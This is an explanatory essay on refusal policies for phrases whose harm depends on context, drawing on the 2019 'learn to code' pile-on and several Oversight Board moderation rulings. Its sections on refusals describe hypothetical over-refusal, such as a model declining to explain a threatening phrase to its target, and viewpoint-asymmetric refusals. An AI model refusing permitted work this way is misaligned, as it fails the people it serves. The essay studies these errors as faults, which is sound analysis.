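# Refusal policies for phrases whose harm depends on context and target

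## How an ordinary phrase becomes harassment

A refusal policy is the set of rules for which requests an AI model declines. Many of these rules cover subjects that are dangerous in themselves, such as weapons. This approach works poorly for context-dependent phrases, which are words or symbols that are harmless in most uses and harmful in some, depending on who sends them, to whom, when, and among what other messages. A number, a charity's slogan, an emoji or a piece of career advice can all be used to harass somebody, and a list of forbidden words that blocks the harassment will also block the ordinary uses. Social media companies faced this problem before AI developers did. Some of the most careful reasoning about it comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds and which independently reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. One of the most instructive failures happened at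 Twitter in 2019, over the phrase "learn to code".

### "Learn to code"

For most of the 2010s, "learn to code" was the slogan of a campaign to teach more people programming. In Kentucky it became associated with coal miners. WGBH's *From Coal to Code* (2016) described Bit Source, a startup in Pikeville that retrained miners as web developers. Nearly 1,000 people applied, the firm hired ten, and nine stayed. Stolberg's *Beyond Coal* (2016), in the New York Times, reported that the founders wanted to prove that Kentucky miners could learn to code. Meanwhile, some journalists used the phrase sarcastically. According to The Ringer's *Learn to Code* (2019), Katie Notopoulos of BuzzFeed made a quiz in 2014 that ridiculed Silicon Valley's belief that programming could fix everything.

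In late January 2019, BuzzFeed, HuffPost and other publishers cut more than 1,000 jobs. As reporters posted on Twitter that they had been laid off, strangers replied "learn to code". Many who joined in saw the joke as turnabout because they believed journalists had said the same thing to miners, though it is doubtful that any had. Media Matters (2019), in *How a myth about journalists telling miners to "learn to code"*, found scant evidence of it and described New York Times coverage of the miners as sympathetic. Media Matters is a progressive watchdog, not a neutral party, but the commentator whose claim it examined had given no example of a laid-off journalist mocking miners. The belief still mattered because it let senders think of the message as satire on the press.

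The targets received threats and abuse as well as satire. *4chan trolls inundate laid off HuffPost, Buzzfeed reporters with death threats* (Collins, 2019), published by NBC News, reports that Nick Wing, who had covered inequality and guns at HuffPost, was emailed an image of hanged bodies with a caption calling for killings. Talia Lavin, a freelance columnist who had just lost her work at HuffPost, received antisemitic and sexist abuse along with threats. She searched 4chan, an anonymous message board, and found users planning the replies and boasting about the fake accounts they would use. She quoted participants who urged each other to repeat the phrase, and one who hoped for suicides, in The New Republic's *The Fetid, Right-Wing Origins of "Learn to Code"*.

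On the morning of January 28, Jon Levine, a media reporter at The Wrap, wrote that Twitter would treat the phrase as abuse if anyone tweeted it at a recently laid-off journalist. Twitter contradicted this about two hours later. In a statement printed by Media Matters, the company said that tweeting the phrase alone "is not a violation", but that sending it with threats or intimidation, or as part of a coordinated campaign, is. *Will Twitter Punish Users Who Tweet 'Learn to Code' at Laid-Off Journalists?* (Soave, 2019) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was responding to "a targeted harassment campaign against specific individuals". According to The Daily Dot (2019), Levine replied that his source had also been a Twitter spokesperson and that the company was backing away from what it had told him.

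The second rule is good in principle, but Twitter's enforcement went wrong in both directions. Twitter left up posts that its rules forbade. Collins found threats, slurs and swastikas directed at Wing still visible hours after they were posted. Twitter also penalized posts that its rules allowed. It suspended the editor in chief of the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, for using the phrase in response to a tweet from the Daily Show, according to Hot Air's *Twitter's Jack Dorsey and Vijaya Gadde on the controversy* (2019). On March 5 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, conceded on Joe Rogan's podcast that the company had probably been "way too aggressive".

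Twitter continued the suspensions regardless. That Friday it suspended Tyler Grant, a Washington Examiner contributor, for criticizing people who were directing "learn to code" at journalists, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jack doesn't want you to #learntocode* (2019). On Sunday it suspended Chuck Ross, a Daily Caller reporter. Ross had quoted Democratic presidential candidate John Hickenlooper's remark that a 34-year-old geologist at ExxonMobil ought to be sharpening other skills, and added "learn to code". The geologist was hypothetical, so the joke targeted no real person. Soave (2019), in *Yes, You Can Get Kicked Off Twitter for Saying 'Learn To Code'*, reported that Ross appealed but deleted the tweet and accepted a 12-hour lock after Twitter told him a decision would take several days.

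By then the dispute had also become political. Donald Trump Jr. asked why the same advice was sound parenting when he gave it to his children but grounds for suspension when he gave it to a journalist. Critics quoted by Fox News compared the case with that of Louis Farrakhan, the Nation of Islam leader, who had kept his account after a tweet likening Jews to termites. Tim Pool, a journalist who appeared on the same podcast as Dorsey, complained that Twitter's errors went in one direction and that "grains of sand make a heap". Weeks earlier, Media Matters had answered the general charge of anti-conservative bias by pointing out that Twitter had wrongly taken down tweets from both the right and the left. Both sides relied on anecdotes, and neither produced the evidence needed to settle the matter, which was pairs of posts that differed only in their politics.

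### What the words mean and what the sender does with them

Philosophers of language distinguish between what a sentence means and what a speaker does by uttering it. *Models as Dogwhistles*, an article in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, gives the example of a customer who tells a barista "I would like a double espresso". The sentence describes a desire, but the customer is using it to place an order. In the same way, a stranger who replies "learn to code" to someone who lost a job an hour ago is taunting them, even though the phrase has the same literal meaning in a college brochure, where it is a recommendation.

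The recipient of an ordinary phrase can recognize it as harassment by asking why anyone would say it here and now. This is how listeners work out what the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, gives a political example. George W. Bush declared his opposition to *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that no black person could be a US citizen. The remark looks pointless, since almost everyone opposes that ruling. But a listener who knows that abortion opponents routinely compare *Dred Scott* with *Roe v. Wade* can infer that Bush was telling those opponents he was against abortion too.

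A laid-off reporter can reason the same way about a message from a stranger. The stranger has never shown any interest in the reporter's career, and the reporter didn't ask for advice. The reporter announced the layoff that morning, and forty other people have already sent exactly the same words. From this, the reporter can conclude that the message isn't advice and that the sender is enjoying the layoff. Apart from the words themselves, this reasoning relies only on the circumstances. If a parent sent the same words to a teenager, the hostile conclusion would no longer follow.

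Coded language complicates this because its words or symbols look ordinary but carry a hostile meaning for people who know the code. They are called dogwhistles when the sender intends them for insiders, and algospeak when the sender wants to get past automated moderation. One of Saul's two main kinds of dogwhistle, the overt kind, is a private message that insiders consciously recognize and others miss. Saul's clearest example in *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) is the number 88, which neo-Nazis use for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. On somebody's sweatshirt, the same number may just be the year they graduated.

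A covert dogwhistle works on people who do not notice it. Saul draws on a 2005 survey experiment by Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley, who asked people whether they would rather spend money on new prisons or on antipoverty programs. Half the respondents read about locking up "violent criminals", the other half about "violent inner city criminals". Respondents' racial attitudes strongly influenced their answers when the question included "inner city", but had no relationship to their answers when it did not.

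The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready argue in *Signaling without Saying* (2024) that standard Gricean implicature, worked out from the literal content of a sentence, is the wrong model for dogwhistles. They instead use game theory to model a speaker who signals a social identity and listeners who differ in whether they pick it up. In *Dogwhistles. Ideology and Trust* (2020), McCready distinguishes "identifying" dogwhistles, in which the speaker covertly signals being a certain sort of person, from "enriching" ones, in which the speaker sends an additional meaning that a listener recovers only after recognizing what sort of person is talking.

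The dispute affects what a moderator should examine. If listeners find the hidden meaning by noticing that a remark is odd in its setting, the moderator should study the setting. But if they find it by recognizing the speaker, moderation requires knowledge of the speaker, and an AI model usually has very little information about who is typing.

"Learn to code" was a dogwhistle only in a loose sense. A dogwhistle hides its meaning from outsiders, but the people who wrote to Lavin wanted her to understand them. Their replies come closer to what the philosopher Elisabeth Camp calls insinuation, in which a speaker wants the listener to get the message but leaves it unstated and will not admit to it. The denial is meant for onlookers. In CJR's *The troll brigade berates laid off journalists* (2019), Lavin described a "patina of plausible deniability" that let senders call anyone who objected a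 snowflake. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that dogwhistles and several related devices share this deniability, and that it helps manipulative political speech spread and look more acceptable.

Some of the messages that arrived with the phrase were fully coded. "Day of the Rope" refers to a mass hanging of political enemies in *The Turner Diaries*, a novel popular on the American far right. A reader who doesn't know the book may see only an odd expression, but when someone sends it to a reporter, it is also a veiled threat.

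Many people repeat a code unknowingly. Saul calls these cases unintentional dogwhistles and holds that people who merely amplify a dogwhistle are not responsible for the original. People also can't always avoid the words. George Soros's name is a widespread antisemitic dogwhistle, but he is also a living person whose work people have reason to discuss. Even an expert can fail to read intent. In 2018, the British politician Jeremy Corbyn was criticized for his earlier support for the painter of a mural full of antisemitic imagery. Saul at first thought Corbyn must have recognized the imagery, but became unsure after many of Saul's own friends failed to see it. A rule that depends on knowing the sender's intent will often go wrong. The target, timing and number of messages are easier to establish.

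### How mild messages add up

On the podcast, Vijaya Gadde, who ran legal, policy and trust and safety at Twitter, defended the company's decision largely by citing the number of tweets. Thousands had gone to a handful of journalists, which Gadde called dogpiling. The transcript of OGJRE's *Twitter Exec Is Questioned About "Learn to Code" Bannings* reads, "It's not about the individual tweet, it is about the volume."

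Suppose 400 people each send a reporter one message, and eight of the messages contain threats. A moderator who judges each message separately will pass the other 392. The reporter still has to look through all 400 to find the eight that may need to be reported to the police. The mild messages also make it harder to find sympathetic replies and job leads, on a day when many of the people laid off were using Twitter to look for work. And they make the reporter's complaint sound silly, because an outsider who samples the replies will mostly find career advice. More broadly, PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* describes online abuse as an enormous strain on mental and physical health and a deterrent to taking part in public debate.

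In coordinated harassment, many people direct messages at one target, so that the total does harm even if each message is mild. Lavin told Collins that some of the signs were replies that began with the same memes before the slurs and threats varied, and many blocks by users in a short time. Gadde added that several of the accounts belonged to people Twitter had already suspended, which only Twitter was well placed to check, and that the company had learned of a campaign organized on another site. Lavin had also learned of a campaign by searching 4chan.

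Pool disputed the second point. He argued that plenty of people had picked up a joke that was also circulating on Reddit and Twitter. He may well have been right about those people, but 4chan users may still have organized a campaign. Whether the three-hundredth sender came from 4chan or got the joke from a cable news segment makes little difference to the person receiving the messages, but it makes a large difference to what that sender deserves. Removing a message and punishing its author are separate decisions, and Twitter treated them as one when it suspended people for the phrase.

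Gadde called the removal of replies to the journalists a "judgment call", made even when a tweet contained no wish of harm. That reasoning holds for those replies, but it doesn't justify suspending Ross, who had not replied to any laid-off journalist or joined a pile-on. In his remark about grains of sand, Pool made the same argument about Twitter's decisions that Gadde made about tweets, that one item proves little and the pattern is what counts.

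### What a platform can see and what a model can see

Twitter had access to much of the evidence Gadde cited because it ran the platform. An AI model that receives a request involving the same phrase does not have the same access.

| | Platform | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Thing to judge | A finished post | A request, before anyone has posted anything |
| Sender | Account history, including earlier suspensions | Usually just the present conversation |
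| Target | The thread, the profile, the news the person has just shared | Whatever the user mentions or pastes in |
| Other senders | Volume, timing, repeated wording, reports from users | Usually nothing |
| Purpose | A guess from the post and its setting | Often the user's own account of it, true or false |
| Options | Remove, restrict, suspend, restore on appeal | Help, help in part, ask a question, decline |

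A user might ask for a wry one-line reply to someone's layoff announcement, built around "learn to code". The two may be old friends who tease each other, or the recipient may be a stranger who has already had six hundred such replies that morning. The request can be worded identically in both cases, and the model can't see the recipient's inbox to tell them apart. A model working as an agent, with a browser and an account to post from, can find out more, but it also sends the message itself.

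The model has one advantage over Twitter, which is that people tell it what they want. A user who asks for two hundred differently worded replies to one named reporter, to be sent from several accounts, has told the model what Twitter had to piece together from account records and activity on another site. This is why the request type matters so much. A user may ask the model to explain the phrase, classify it, translate it, write one message or write many. Explaining "learn to code" to a puzzled parent doesn't send anyone a message. Writing in bulk supplies the volume, which is the part of the harm that a lone harasser finds hardest to produce.

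Unlike Twitter, which hosted other people's words, a model writes the words itself, and a user may send them unedited. This help is trivial for a single reply, since anyone can type three words unaided, but it is substantial for a campaign. It can also make the campaign harder to detect. Lavin recognized the attack because the replies were uniform, and a platform's moderators would find it harder to connect two hundred replies that a model had carefully varied. Twitter could also restore a tweet or take one down after the fact, but a model's developer cannot recall text that a user has copied.

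### Refusals and the errors around them

A model refuses when it declines all or part of a user's request, and a refusal can be right or wrong. Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have helped with. For example, a reporter who pastes in a day's replies and asks what "Day of the Rope" means, and whether to be worried, needs a direct answer. A model that refuses because of the phrase fails the person the rule is meant to protect. The opposite error is missed harassment, in which a model helps with a request that it should have recognized as harassment, such as the request for the two hundred replies.

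The two errors resemble a platform's over-enforcement and under-enforcement. A rule based on vocabulary can reduce one only by increasing the other, because the same words appear in both kinds of request. A stricter version would block more harassers, but also more people in the position of Ross and Grant. The requests differ in their target, timing, quantity and intended use, so a workable rule has to depend on those.

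Viewpoint asymmetry is a different kind of fault, in which a model treats similar requests differently because of the opinion they express or the side they target. For example, a model might write a joke telling laid-off miners to retrain as programmers but decline the same joke about laid-off reporters, or the reverse. Either response might be defensible on its own, so an evaluator can find the fault only by comparing them.

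## Reading a slogan, symbol or emoji aimed at a group

The "learn to code" replies went to individual reporters. Other context-dependent phrases target a whole group, often without naming it, so a reader has to work out both what the symbol means and whom it is about. The Oversight Board has published detailed accounts of how it interprets such posts. Users can appeal to the Board when Meta removes their post or leaves up one they reported, and Meta can refer questions to it. Panels of five members prepare the decisions, and the full Board approves them by majority vote. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The Board can't hear every appeal, so it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, according to *Board to Consider How Meta Should Respect Political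 Expression in Kenya*.

Because of that selection, the decisions are useful for studying how to read a post but not for estimating error rates, which would require a random sample of posts. The Board picks posts that are difficult or that look like mistakes, and in several of the cases below Meta admitted its error as soon as the Board had chosen the case. If the Board overturns Meta in most of its cases, that doesn't mean Meta is wrong most of the time, nor does it show whether over-enforcement or under-enforcement is more common.

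### The monkey emoji

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025. In the first, a Facebook user in Brazil shared a scene from the film *The Hangover*, dubbed into Portuguese, in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. The user labeled one character "Barcelona" and the other "Real Madrid" and added text about boys becoming prominent in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji.

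The video doesn't mention race, so a viewer has to infer the racist meaning. The two clubs compete to sign young Brazilian players and the two characters compete for a monkey, so the monkey stands for the players. Many of those players are Black, and rival fans had already compared some of them to monkeys. One was Real Madrid's Vinícius Júnior, after whom the state of Rio de Janeiro named a 2023 law against racism at sporting events. A defender of the video could say that it is a joke about the transfer market and that the monkey is there only because the film has one. The caption weakens this defense, because the user chose to repeat the one element that insults the players.

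The second post is easier to interpret. An Instagram user in Ireland had posted a video describing teenagers shouting a racist slur at a Black woman in the street, and urging people to reject racism. Another user replied that they did not support the message, hoped that the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to having fun in the street with all the monkey emojis. The emoji replaces a noun, and the thread was about Black people in Ireland, not animals. The commenter also hoped for more of the behavior that the video condemned.

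Meta's classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as violating and non-violating, flagged both posts as possible violations but left them up. The Brazilian video was classified as within the rules. In the Irish case, the classifier took no action because it couldn't confidently identify the comment's language as English. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but Meta's systems did not prioritize either post for human review. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta removed them in July 2025, after the Board had selected the cases.

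Meta blamed ambiguity, incomplete review, mistakes in applying its guidance to visual cues, and problems with language and tools. One fault sent the Brazilian video first to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. That fault can't explain the Irish comment, and neither can a gap in the rules. Reviewers missed how the comment used the monkey emoji even though Meta's public policy gives comparing Black people to apes as an example of forbidden dehumanizing speech, and its internal guidance lists the emoji as one way to make the comparison.

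Meta told the Board that it does not consider any emoji violating in itself, because meanings vary between users and regions. It asks reviewers to look at the image, the caption, any text over the image, the main post and related comments. The Board agreed with this approach. But Meta also said that its classifiers prioritize removing only explicit violations, to limit wrongful takedowns. This conflicts with judging emoji in context, because a user who replaces a slur with an emoji is deliberately avoiding an explicit violation, and the classifiers will usually miss the post. The large language models that Meta now uses as a second check wouldn't have helped either, since they mainly review posts that another system has already flagged for removal.

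The Oversight Board's own research supports Meta's refusal to ban the emoji. The Board examined the 150 public posts with the most engagement that used the emoji on Facebook and Instagram between October 2024 and October 2025. The emoji most often accompanied videos of monkeys, memes or lighthearted pranks. In discussions of Black people, some users used it to dehumanize their targets and others to point out racism. Some users who appeared to be Black applied it to themselves or joked with it, though the Board couldn't verify who they were. Many posts about football were dehumanizing, often toward particular players, and a smaller number discussed or condemned the abuse.

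So the subject of a post changes what the emoji probably means. A general ban would mostly remove animal videos, but a reviewer who knew only that a post was about a Brazilian footballer would have good reason to look more closely. The study supports few conclusions beyond that, because the Board published no counts for the different uses, and choosing posts by engagement favors viral content over the short replies where a lot of abuse appears. The Board cites figures from the English players' union and the data company Signify that give some idea of what a filter that checks only words would miss. Of the racially abusive tweets they found in 2020, 29% took the form of emojis.

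Cohen Montemayor (2025), in *CyberWell Policy Recommendations*, describes a Jewish influencer who posted a family photo for the Jewish New Year and got replies from two users containing only hostile emojis. Anyone who saw those replies without the photo would have no basis for judging them. Cohen Montemayor, writing to the Board for CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sensibly recommended that moderators judge such replies by the original post and by how the target identifies. The same submission asks Meta to flag and remove posts with certain combinations of emojis and keywords, which is riskier because people condemning the abuse will often use the same combination.

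The Board concluded that Meta had to remove both posts because they compared Black people to monkeys and encouraged hostility toward them. It also said the Brazilian video was inciting "likely and imminent" discrimination and hostile action. Its support for this claim was thin. It cited widespread racism in football and the video's 22,000 views, neither of which shows that any viewer was about to act. The Board didn't need the claim, since Meta's rule forbids the comparison whether or not harm is imminent. The published decision records no dissent.

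The Board made three recommendations, and Meta's replies are in Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), which the company updated in April 2026.

- Meta should audit the data with which it trains its classifiers and keep adding examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses. Meta marked this "implementing in full". However, it mostly described what it already did, such as updating the data daily, and promised to consider sharing relevant insights in a confidential update. The Board had asked for the detailed results of a first audit.
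- Meta should bring together its existing measures against hateful campaigns so that they protect people whom the senders imply but don't name. Meta replied that it already does this work and would give no further updates. It cited, among other things, its rule on directed mass harassment, which covers attempts to mobilize a large group against a specific subject.
- Meta should monitor hateful emoji use before, during and just after major sporting events, such as the 2026 World Cup. Meta agreed in full and described working groups that prepare for each event and review the results afterward.

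The second reply is the least satisfactory. In both posts the sender only implied who the targets were, and Meta's reviewers made their mistake on this point.

### A slogan with several meanings

The monkey emoji has many harmless uses and one notorious hostile one, and people broadly agree on which is which, but they may disagree about what a political slogan ordinarily means. "From the River to the Sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. The Palestinian protest movement's use of the phrase goes back to the UN partition plan of the late 1940s. Hamas adopted it in its 2017 charter, and the 1977 platform of Israel's Likud party used a variation to claim the same land for Israel alone. Some people use the slogan to demand equal rights or self-determination for Palestinians. Others use it to call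 for the destruction of Israel and the removal of its Jewish population. After October 7, 2023, many Jews heard it as a defense of the Hamas attack.

The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) covers three pieces of Facebook content from November 2023. The first was a comment on a video whose caption called for a ceasefire. The comment included the slogan as a hashtag, a hashtag about defunding Israel, and hearts in the colors of the Palestinian flag. The second was an image of watermelon slices, a symbol of Palestinian solidarity, arranged to spell out the slogan. The third was a statement in which a Canadian community organization harshly condemned Israel and expressed solidarity with Palestinian Muslims, Christians and anti-Zionist Jews. The Board upheld Meta's decisions to leave all three up. It found that each showed signs of solidarity with Palestinians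 and that none called for violence or exclusion or mentioned Hamas.

A majority held that the slogan on its own can't count as a call to violence or as support for Hamas. Meta may remove a post containing it only because of something else in the post, such as an image of a paraglider, which recalls how some of the attackers entered Israel. The majority rejected banning the phrase, removing it by default, and even using it as a signal to trigger enforcement or review.

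That last position is harder to defend than the other two, because a speaker loses nothing if a competent person reviews a post and leaves it up. But the majority had practical reasons to distrust Meta's review. Meta relied heavily on automation that reads context badly, and earlier in the war it had lowered the confidence its systems needed before removing a post, so more review would probably have meant more wrongful removals. An AI developer faces a similar choice, because a phrase that prompts a model to read a request more carefully can easily come to prompt a refusal.

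A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post contains clear signals that the user does not endorse Hamas or the October 7 attack. These members thought that the attack had changed the phrase's meaning and that its older ambiguity no longer excused it. They agreed that all three posts contained clear signals and should stay up, so the disagreement is about the slogan posted without context. The minority's default would require speakers to make a peaceful intention explicit, while the majority's leaves Jewish readers to live with ambiguous posts, some of which are hostile. The minority's rule would also be easy to evade, since someone who supported the attack could add a ceasefire hashtag.

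Neither side had good data. Researchers working for the Oversight Board found about 1,400 uses of the English phrase on Facebook in the six months before the attack and 82,082 between the attack and March 23, 2024. They found no posts that explicitly called for the death of Jews or supported the attack. But their tool couldn't show posts that Meta had already removed, so the worst uses would have been missing from the sample.

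### The Rabat test

The Board used the Rabat test to judge whether the posts could incite violence or discrimination. The test has six factors, taken from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on when advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred becomes incitement. The Board applied them in the slogan cases roughly as follows.

- Context: what is happening around the statement. The users posted during the war in Gaza, in response to it, while both antisemitic and anti-Muslim incidents were rising.
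- Speaker: the person's position or status. Nothing linked the users or pages to Hamas or showed that they supported it.
- Intent: whether the speaker means to incite. The Board inferred this from the rest of each post and found no such intent.
- Content and form: what the speaker says, and in what style or medium. The posts used the phrase as a slogan, alongside expressions of solidarity.
- Extent: how widely the statement spreads. The watermelon image had about 8 million views and the other two posts had few. The Board held that wide reach does not justify removal when the risk of harm is unclear.
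- Likelihood of harm, including how soon it might happen. The Board found no likely or imminent violence or discrimination.

The six factors do not produce a score. The minority accepted the same list but reached a different default because it gave more weight to context after October 7.

The test also sets a higher bar than a company needs to meet. As the Board interprets it, a state must show imminent harm before restricting speech as incitement. A state can fine or imprison people, while Meta can only take down posts and close accounts, so the Board doesn't hold Meta to that standard. An AI model that declines to write something restricts its user even less, because the user can still write the text without help. A developer therefore doesn't have to predict imminent violence before its model refuses to compare an ethnic group to vermin. The test's factors are still useful questions to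 ask about a request, though a model usually can't answer the ones about the speaker's status and the extent of distribution.

Flags raise the same problem as slogans. In the slogan decision, the Board quoted the UN Human Rights Committee, which holds that people should generally be free to display flags, even ones that recall a painful past, unless the symbol is "directly and predominantly associated" with incitement. In 2025 the Board ruled on two Facebook posts that displayed South Africa's apartheid-era flag. One showed a white soldier carrying the flag and urged people who had served under it to share the post, and the other included it among nostalgic pictures. A majority upheld Meta's decision to leave both posts up because neither clearly advocated segregation or called for violence or discrimination. This case is harder than the slogan because the flag flew over a racist state for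 more than four decades, and there are fewer innocent explanations for displaying it fondly.

### When a platform gives a word one meaning

Meta had already tried something close to the minority's approach to the slogan with the Arabic word "shaheed". The word is usually translated as "martyr", but speakers also use it for soldiers and for victims of accidents, disasters and terrorist attacks, and some parents give it to their children as a name. Meta removed every post that used the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals and organizations, without its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, and admitted that many of the removed posts were never meant as praise.

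In February 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board what to do about its ban on calling listed people "shaheed", and the Board replied in March 2024. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) gives examples of what the ban covered. If a road was named after a listed person and the name included the honorific, Meta would remove a resident's complaint about the state of the road. It would also remove a human rights defender's account of a government executing a listed person without trial, if the account called the person "shaheed".

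The Board told Meta to stop treating the word as a violation and to look for a signal of violence beside it. It accepted three such signals:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon, or advocacy of doing so;
- a reference to an attack that Meta has designated under the same policy.

Meta had proposed six signals. The Board dropped military language and references to arson, looting or other destruction because they were too broad. It dropped calls for violence because another rule already covered them. It narrowed the last signal on its list, which in Meta's version had included any known violent incident. It also restored the exceptions for content that contains a signal, since a news report on a dead militant will often show him holding a gun.

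Some members dissented. One group wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organizations do use the word to glorify killers, which may draw in recruits. Another preferred caution because nobody had adequate data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. Some favored an intermediate option, in which Meta would check a post for signals of violence only after establishing that it was reporting, discussing or condemning. Meta had warned that this would be harder to build and would need much more human review. The majority thought the ban clearly damaged ordinary speech while the link to violence was unclear, and noted that Meta's other rules against glorifying terrorists would remain in force.

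The evidence tended to support the majority. After October 7, researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts containing the word and found two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties. As with the slogan, the researchers couldn't see what Meta had removed. Meta, which could see those posts, told the Board that use of the word had not changed during the crisis. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2023), the company then tested the three signals on real posts from important markets. In July 2024 it reported that they caught the most potentially harmful content without a disproportionate effect on speech. It committed to replacing its own ban with this narrower rule, but published no figures with the announcement.

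A Kenyan case from 2025 shows the same fault in a list of slurs. Meta had designated "tugeges" as a slur, and BAKE's *Meta's Oversight Board to Review Political Expression and Hate Speech in Kenya* describes it as a derogatory term for the Kikuyu, one of Kenya's ethnic groups. A Facebook user wrote it in a comment on a political post. According to Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025), the post accused a former deputy president, who is Kikuyu, of endorsing Raila Odinga, a Luo candidate for an African Union position, to win over Luo voters. Citizen Digital's *Meta oversight body considers company's treatment of political expression in Kenya* reported that Meta's systems removed the comment automatically and a human reviewer upheld the removal.

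The Oversight Board reversed the decision in *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*. It explained that the comment described a group of Kenyan voters negatively, but that the word did not meet Meta's definition of a slur because it did not inherently create discriminatory exclusion and intimidation. The Board held that the word should not have been on the slur list when the user wrote the comment. Human review was of little use here because once a word is on the list, a reviewer who is asked whether a post contains a slur can only say yes.

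### Targets that nobody names

In the "shaheed" and Kenyan cases, Meta read too much into a word. It has also made the opposite mistake, refusing to recognize a target until someone named it.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) is about an edited version of Disney's *The Pied Piper*, which a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. The editor changed the town's name from Hamelin to Knin. Rats overrun it because they want a "pure rat country", until a piper from the village of Čavoglave leads them away and herds them into a tractor. The narrator says the rats vanished forever and everyone lived happily ever after. Neither the caption nor the video mentions Serbs.

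A Croatian viewer would have easily recognized the rats as Serbs. During the war of the 1990s, Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state. Croatian forces retook the city in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly involved the killing and forcible disappearance of Serb civilians, and some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb war song, and the rats sing about a Serbian leader from the Second World War. Any one of these details might be a coincidence, but together they can only refer to Serbs. Comments under the video and user reports confirmed that the audience had understood the reference.

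Users reported the cartoon 397 times. About 40 reviewers, all Croatian speakers who probably knew the history too, decided that it broke no rule, and none sent it to Meta's specialists. Meta had told reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to assess intent, and the Board inferred that they took the policy to require an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. Meta itself first decided that the cartoon violated only the spirit of the policy, and later that it violated the letter. When 40 people follow the same faulty instruction, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's answer, and the same is true when a model gives the same answer 40 times.

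The Oversight Board ordered the cartoon's removal and recommended that Meta tell its reviewers the policy covers implicit references that people would reasonably understand. The Board also read the tractor as a veiled threat because it reminded Serbs of a violent expulsion. Meta had argued that a threat needed a more overt connection to that violence. The Board did not think the cartoon would cause imminent harm, but it approved removal, reasoning that a company may act against posts that encourage violence less directly.

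The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* (2024) concerns a post that identified its target with an image instead of a name. In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with a pun on curtains that hang themselves and a line about spring cleaning followed by a heart. The user's profile said "I am a transphobe". Eleven people filed twelve reports about the post. Meta's systems closed ten of them automatically, and the reviewers who saw the other two found no violation.

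Meta told the Board that this outcome fitted a strict reading of its guidelines, which treats an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept rather than on people. The company later found that reading flawed because a concept can't hang itself, so the pun makes sense only if the curtain stands for transgender people, who have a high rate of suicide. Linguists the Board consulted added that the Polish for "spring cleaning" can, in some contexts, mean getting rid of unwanted people. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up.

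This joke would not have been on any list of codes. Experts told the Board that curtains were not a recurring code for transgender people, so the user seems to have made it up for the occasion. The Board called such improvisation "malign creativity", a term from the Wilson Center, a research institute. A reader can recognize it only by considering what the picture and the words mean together.

The Oversight Board listed five signs Meta should have noticed in the Polish post: the hanging pun, the cleaning line, the user's description of themselves in a country with high hostility toward LGBT people, the number of reports and appeals, and how high that number was given how little the post had spread. The last two are weaker than the others because people can organize to report a post they dislike. Reports are a good reason to review a post, but they are weak grounds for removing it. The watermelon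 image, for example, drew 951 reports, many times more than the Polish post, and broke no rule.

### A checklist of clues

The table below lists the clues that influenced these decisions and marks which ones a model could see in a request. The clues differ in strength, and their number doesn't decide a case. The Irish comment needed only one sentence and the thread above it, while the Knin cartoon needed four or five historical references. Signs of solidarity, mourning, reporting and condemnation all counted in a request's favor in these cases, and a model that searches only for signs of hostility will miss them.

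A request may also contain less context than the finished post. If someone asks a model for a funny caption with a monkey emoji but doesn't mention the video it will accompany, the request leaves out everything that made the Brazilian post racist.

| Clue | Where it mattered | Can a model see it in a request? |
|---|---|---|
| A symbol takes the place of a word for people | Irish comment | Yes, if the user supplies the sentence or asks for it |
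| The post or thread that the message answers | Irish comment; slogan under the ceasefire video | Only if the user pastes or describes it |
| Picture and words together mean more than either alone | Brazilian video; Polish curtain | Yes, if the user uploads the picture or asks for one |
| Places, songs, flags or past events that point to an unnamed group | Knin cartoon; Polish curtain | Often, if the model knows the local history |
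| A comparison to animals, or approval of a group's death or expulsion | Monkey emoji cases; Knin cartoon; Polish post | Yes, once the model has identified the group |
| A weapon, a stated wish to use one, or a reference to a terrorist attack | "Shaheed" | Yes |
| Solidarity, mourning, reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation | Slogan; "shaheed" | Yes, though the user may misstate the purpose |
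| The speaker's declared views | Polish user's profile | Only if they come up in the conversation |
| The speaker's position, or ties to a violent group | Slogan | Rarely |
| Recent events and local hostility toward the group | Football racism; Ireland; Poland; the slogan after October 7 | Partly; very recent events may require a search |
| Reactions and reports from people who saw the post | Knin cartoon; Polish post | No, because nobody has seen it yet |
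| How far the message spreads | Knin cartoon; given no weight for the watermelon image | No, unless the user describes the audience or asks for many copies |

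## Reading a phrase aimed at a particular person

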